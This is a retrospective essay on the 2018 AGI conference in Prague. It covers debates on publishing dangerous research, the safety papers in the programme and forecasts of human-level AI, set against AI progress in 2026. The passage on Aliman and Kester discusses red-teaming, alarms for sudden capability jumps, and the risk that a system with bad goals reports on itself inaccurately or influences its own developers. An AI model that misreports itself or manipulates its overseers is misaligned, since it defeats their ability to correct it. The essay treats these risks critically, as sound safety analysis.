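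A member of the audience asked what a scientist should do after discovering how to build an AGI that was evil or could only do harm. Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* reported five answers. Siegelmann said the scientist should publish at once. She had told the magazine earlier that no technology is evil, though people may misuse it, and others might find good uses for the algorithm. The questioner then explained that no good could ever come of it, but Futurism reported no second answer from Siegelmann.

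Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, said, "Don't publish it!" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, agreed, saying that scientists have to think about the effects of what they share. Turchin compared the AGI to a grenade, saying that nobody should give one to a small child but a trained soldier might be trusted with one. Tak Lo, a partner at Zeroth.ai, offered to buy it, which drew laughter.

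The question was easier than the ones scientists face, because there is no reason to publish an invention that can only do harm. Siegelmann's first answer fits ordinary research better, since most research has both good and bad uses. None of the five answers, as Futurism reported them, considered that someone else might make the same discovery.

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that the weaknesses existed but withheld their methods (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

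That is a compromise between publishing and silence, and it makes sense because the newer post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. Secrecy only has to last until people have switched to them, though it may not last much longer, since two companies made such discoveries within months. In the Prague question, there was no remedy, so secrecy would have had to last forever. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but those attacks didn't affect any system in use.

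### Safety in the AGI-18 programme

The race panel was separate from the research programme, where safety had a much smaller place, judging by paper titles. Two of the 29 papers in AGI-18's schedule mention safety or ethics in their titles, and neither was among the 19 talks. Both were posters. They were Andrej Dameski's ethical framework for AI entities and *Hybrid Strategies Towards Safe "Self-Aware" Superintelligent Systems*, by Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester.

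Counting titles misses papers that discuss safety in the text, and a looser criterion would add Anton Kolonin's poster on empathy-driven AI. But even three papers would be only a tenth of the programme, at a conference whose participants were trying to build human-level AI.

Aliman and Kester's paper, in the volume edited by Iklé and colleagues, is about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to have. They used "self-aware" in a technical sense, to describe an AGI that can check how well it is meeting its goals, change its behaviour accordingly, and tell people what it found and decided. They argued that this would make the system more transparent, easier to control and quicker to correct its mistakes.

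They didn't think self-awareness was enough, since a system can monitor itself perfectly while pursuing a bad goal. They proposed three more safeguards. Developers should assume from the start that somebody will try to deceive the system with corrupted inputs. An outside "red team" should regularly attack it and try to provoke unethical behaviour. Automatic tests should measure its abilities and raise an alarm if these suddenly increase. One such test would use optical illusions, because a system's mistakes can show how its perception works.

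The last part of the paper is about the developers. People are biased and often unsure what they value, so Aliman and Kester wanted to improve the developers too, with training against bias and eventually technology such as brain-computer interfaces. The AGI itself might teach them.

The safeguards are sensible. Testing a model's abilities before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with cryptography, follows the same idea. The case for self-awareness is weaker. An AGI's reports about itself make it transparent only if they are accurate, and Aliman and Kester gave no way to check them. Letting the AGI train its developers makes this worse, because a system with bad goals could then influence the people responsible for spotting those goals. The paper includes no experiment or working system.

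### Worley's impressions and the replies

Worley attended all four days and published his impressions. Many of the researchers he met thought AGI needed only the normal caution of any engineering discipline. He attributed this to their not having thought deeply about safety, and to the difficulty of accepting an idea that would disrupt their life's work. He took many notes on the talks but kept most of them private, in case they helped somebody build AGI sooner.

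These impressions come from one man who already believed that AGI was dangerous, and his explanation is uncharitable to people who may simply have disagreed with him. But his description fits the AGI-18 programme.

Some people at the conference recognized the danger of general AI but still wanted to build it. Jan Romportl, of the Czech company AI Startup Incubator, told journalists beforehand that intelligence and values are independent, so nobody can guarantee that a general AI will be friendly. He still thought humanity should take the risk, because AI might be the only way to solve its global existential problems, Technický týdeník reported. This may justify building general AI eventually, but not before anyone knows how to make it safe.

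One researcher told Worley that he had an idea that might move AI in a dangerous direction and didn't know whether to publish it. Worley suggested contacting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation in California. The conversation led Worley to propose a "sink" for dangerous research, a trusted body to which anyone could take such an idea. He recommended MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as the sink.

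Readers raised several objections online. One thought most AI researchers wouldn't accept either institute, since few knew their work, and preferred a network with a better reputation, such as the Partnership on AI. This reader suggested that the network could begin by reviewing research with immediate risks, like new methods of surveillance, and gain experience before AGI arrived. Another asked what would count as dangerous, since almost all AI research does more for general AI than for safety. Worley replied that the service was for people who were already worried about their own ideas.

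A third reader asked what would happen after a researcher made contact. Worley didn't know, but the body might advise publishing without certain details or keeping the idea secret. He thought much of the value would lie in giving researchers somebody to talk through the consequences with. This would be useful, but it's much less than a system for controlling dangerous knowledge, and it does nothing about researchers who aren't worried.

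Rosa agreed that many AGI researchers partly or completely ignored safety. In his experience, they usually hadn't spent enough time on it, and most changed their minds once they learned more. To help people picture the risk, he recommended the film *Life*, in which an alien organism grows stronger and kills without regard for human values. But another reader, who ran a local safety group, had found that the members who understood the ideas best were less interested in safety than in building AGI.

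People also disagreed about whether safety can be a separate job. One reader argued that an outside adviser can't add it to a finished design, just as nobody studies "bridges that don't fall down" apart from bridges. Worley answered that most people in Prague were working on something more like mortar, which matters to a bridge's safety in ways that are hard to describe until somebody designs the bridge. He hoped to be at least halfway to his goals by the next HLAI conference, which he expected in 2020.

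## Forecasts made in Prague and how they look in December 2026

### The attendee poll

During the conference, GoodAI and Goertzel's company SingularityNET asked attendees online when they expected human-level AI. The largest group, 37%, expected it within about ten years. Another 28% thought it would take up to twenty, and 2% thought nobody would ever build it.

Reports differ on which answer the largest group chose. Futurism reported it as "within 10 years" in an article that the World Economic Forum republished as *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) gives it as five to ten years. Afanasjeva used the same range when she told Velinger that more than 40% had picked it by the middle of the conference. She worked for one of the companies running the poll,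 so her version is probably closer to what respondents saw.

The difference matters because a poll with a "five to ten years" option may also have had one for "under five years". The reported answers add up to only 67%, and no report gives the other third's answers. Some of them may have expected human-level AI in under five years.

None of these reports gives the number of respondents, the exact question or a definition of human-level AI. Neither does GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018), a short notice that describes the poll as practice for a global survey of public opinion. Without the number of respondents, the 37% could represent 185 people if 500 attendees answered, or about 11 if only 30 did.

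Counting from August 2018, "five to ten years" means between August 2023 and August 2028, and "twenty years" means by 2038. About twenty months of the first period remain.

The poll also asked about threats, and 59% of respondents were worried about military uses of AI and 39% about surveillance, according to Future Timeline. It also mentions centralisation, privacy and poor education about AI as common concerns. These are all about what people might do with AI or fail to learn about it. The reported answers do not include losing control of the AI itself, which worried Worley and several other prize winners, but it may not have been an option.

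### Why the answers came out early

People who work on AGI tend to expect it sooner than other researchers do. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, gave two reasons in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers probably know the most about the problem, so their answers still have some value.

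Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran a more careful survey at the same conference, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They approached attendees at random and received 45 complete replies from Prague and 119 from two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm that July, which allows a direct comparison. They asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks people are paid for, at least as well as a typical person, and avoided the term AGI.

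Across all three conferences, the median respondent gave even odds that one broadly capable system could do 90% of those tasks within 32.5 years, or by about 2051. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years, or 2068. The Prague attendees expected both much sooner. For the 90% system, the statistical model gives Prague a coefficient of −0.687 on the logarithm of the number of years, which means people there expected to wait roughly half as long (e^−0.687 ≈ 0.50) as people in Stockholm with the same kind of job, region and gender. They were also more confident, giving narrower ranges.

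Attendees of earlier AGI conferences had also given optimistic dates. Twenty-one attendees of AGI-09 estimated in 2009 when AI would pass a Turing test, which requires passing for a person in a written conversation. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Two years later, nearly half of 60 respondents at AGI-11 expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*.

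At least 65% of respondents in Prague expected human-level AI within twenty years, while nearly half at AGI-11 had expected it within nineteen. This partly supports Goertzel's claim to the press that a growing number of experts expected AGI soon. But the Prague poll was open to attendees of a conference with public sessions, so the increase may have come from asking different people.

If anything, mainstream researchers were moving in the opposite direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included 49 machine-learning researchers who had also answered in 2016. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076.

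### The speakers' dates and reasons

The speakers disagreed much more than the poll suggests. Beridze, of the UN, saw "absolutely no indication that we are anywhere near AGI" and thought it might never arrive. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AGI might be possible within 50 years, but that researchers would first have to understand many things they didn't yet understand.

John Langford of Microsoft hoped to see human-level AI in his lifetime, if he was lucky. He explained his caution by saying that computers could plan well and could learn, but that nobody had found a good way to combine the two. Siegelmann didn't think general AI was close either. She was more hopeful about lifelong learning, her own field, because it had a clear direction and a way to measure progress.

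Goertzel, the most specific of the optimists, thought researchers already had the core algorithms and only needed to connect them differently, which would take less than ten years. Rosa was confident that general AI could happen "any day" but declined to predict whether it would take three years or thirty, so no date could prove the forecast wrong.

On the last day, several speakers also named dates in a closing round that was almost entirely for fun. World Economic Forum readers were warned that some answers were jokes and others pure guesses.

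| Speaker | Answer in the closing round | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | His 60th birthday | 8 December 2026 |
| Pavel Kordik, Czech Technical University | Five years or later | 2023 or later |
| Marek Rosa | Ten years | 2028 |
| Ryota Kanai | 2030 | 2030 |
| John Langford | Maybe 20 years | 2038 |
| Tomas Mikolov | 50 years | 2068 |
| Kenneth Stanley, Uber AI Labs | Between 20 and 2,000 years | 2038 to 4018 |

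Goertzel joked that he would delay AGI until his birthday to have a better party. Rosa picked ten years because anything can happen in that time. Kordik's more useful reason was that he thought human-level AI was very hard to define, which makes any date for it hard to check.

### The investors' case for public money

The panel GoodAI called "Investing in AGI and Innovation Policy" was pessimistic about private funding. Its six members agreed that AGI was too far away for venture capitalists, who want their money back, with a profit, in five to ten years at most. Jakub Kotowski of MSD thought the wait was too uncertain even for companies the size of Google, according to Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*.

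The panel wanted governments to pay instead, since they have no shareholders waiting for a return. Once public research had produced some promising solutions, private investors could take over the best ones. Marian Gazdik, of the start-up network Startup Grind, compared investors to sheep that wait for someone else to make the first big move.

Nobody on the panel had a concrete plan for spending the public money. Some panelists suggested that governments give it to private fund managers like themselves, and Futurism advised readers to be skeptical of that proposal.

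The investors and the poll's largest group can't both have been right, because AGI five to ten years away would fall within the period that venture capitalists accept. The panel's host was also already funding research on general AI with money Rosa had made from computer games, though $10 million was a small sum for the task.

Private investors have since funded AI on a scale the panel thought impossible. Anthropic, which started in 2021 and builds some of the most capable general models, went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported that it raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its early investors could therefore sell at a profit after about five years, at the short end of the panel's range.

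The panel wrongly assumed that a company would have nothing to sell until it had built AGI. AI companies have instead sold each model along the way to office workers, programmers and other businesses. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. These sales refute the claim that only governments would pay for the attempt to build AGI, though they don't prove that AGI has arrived or that the companies' shares are worth their price.

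The respondents at AGI-09 now seem to have made a different mistake about money. When asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding, they moved their forecasts by only a few years. (Because of a typing error, some were asked about $1 billion.) They may have thought that AGI needed ideas more than money. Much of the progress since then has come from training ever larger models, which is extremely expensive.

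### What deep learning was missing

Worley had the impression that nearly everyone at the conference thought the deep learning of the time lacked some key ingredients of general intelligence. He did not name the ingredients. He concluded that deep learning was not on the path to AGI, though it might produce systems that were superhuman in a narrow field.

His conclusion goes further than the view he reported, because a method can be incomplete and still be the right one to build on. There was also some dissent, since the AGI-18 volume edited by Iklé and colleagues includes Eray Özkural's paper *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*. The editors took neither side. They called the AI of the time advanced statistics, but their list of breakthroughs included both deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided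 by a reward.

The leading models of 2026 are deep neural networks, and reinforcement learning has driven much of their recent progress in mathematics and programming. If reinforcement learning was one of the missing ingredients, the researchers in Prague were right that deep learning needed something more. But it was already on the editors' list, so it was hardly the new paradigm Worley expected.

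Deep learning has also got much further than his conclusion suggests. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. People still chose the problems and suggested the first strategies.

The stronger evidence against Worley is that one model can now do many unrelated things, since a brilliant mathematics program could still be narrow. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a small USB keyboard with no public instructions for programming it and asking for a game console. The model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games. It also turned a notoriously hard 1941 poetry course into a website and planned a business that sells advance notice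 of public building projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had written it.

Langford's technical objection has aged badly too. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software. A model would probably have to combine learning and planning to finish such a task.

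The 27 hours are only a rough estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

### How close AI is to human level

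The same models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on these tasks too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

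The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82% by November. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and even with a score of 82%, somebody may still have to find and redo the parts the model got wrong.

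Whether this counts as human-level AI depends on the definition. Mollick uses a fairly easy one, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Under the task-based definition that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used in Prague, AI is much further away, because much paid work is physical or involves dealing with people face to face. The attendee poll had no published definition, so even in August 2028 people could argue about whether the 37% were right.

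DeepMind's founders now give dates close to those of the Prague optimists. Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning an AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). That range runs from the second half of 2028, about when the poll's ten years run out, to the second half of 2029, shortly before Kanai's 2030. Hassabis sets a demanding test for AGI, which is whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity.

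Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence Vadinský had tried to turn into a better test, is more optimistic but uses a lower standard. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Both men have spent their careers trying to build AGI, so the two reasons for distrusting the Prague poll apply to them too.

However, recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative. November's figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks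 by then.

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared eighteen months of AI forecasts with what happened. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to take Goertzel and Rosa more seriously than most AI researchers would have in 2018, but still to expect human-level AI somewhat later than the two predicted.
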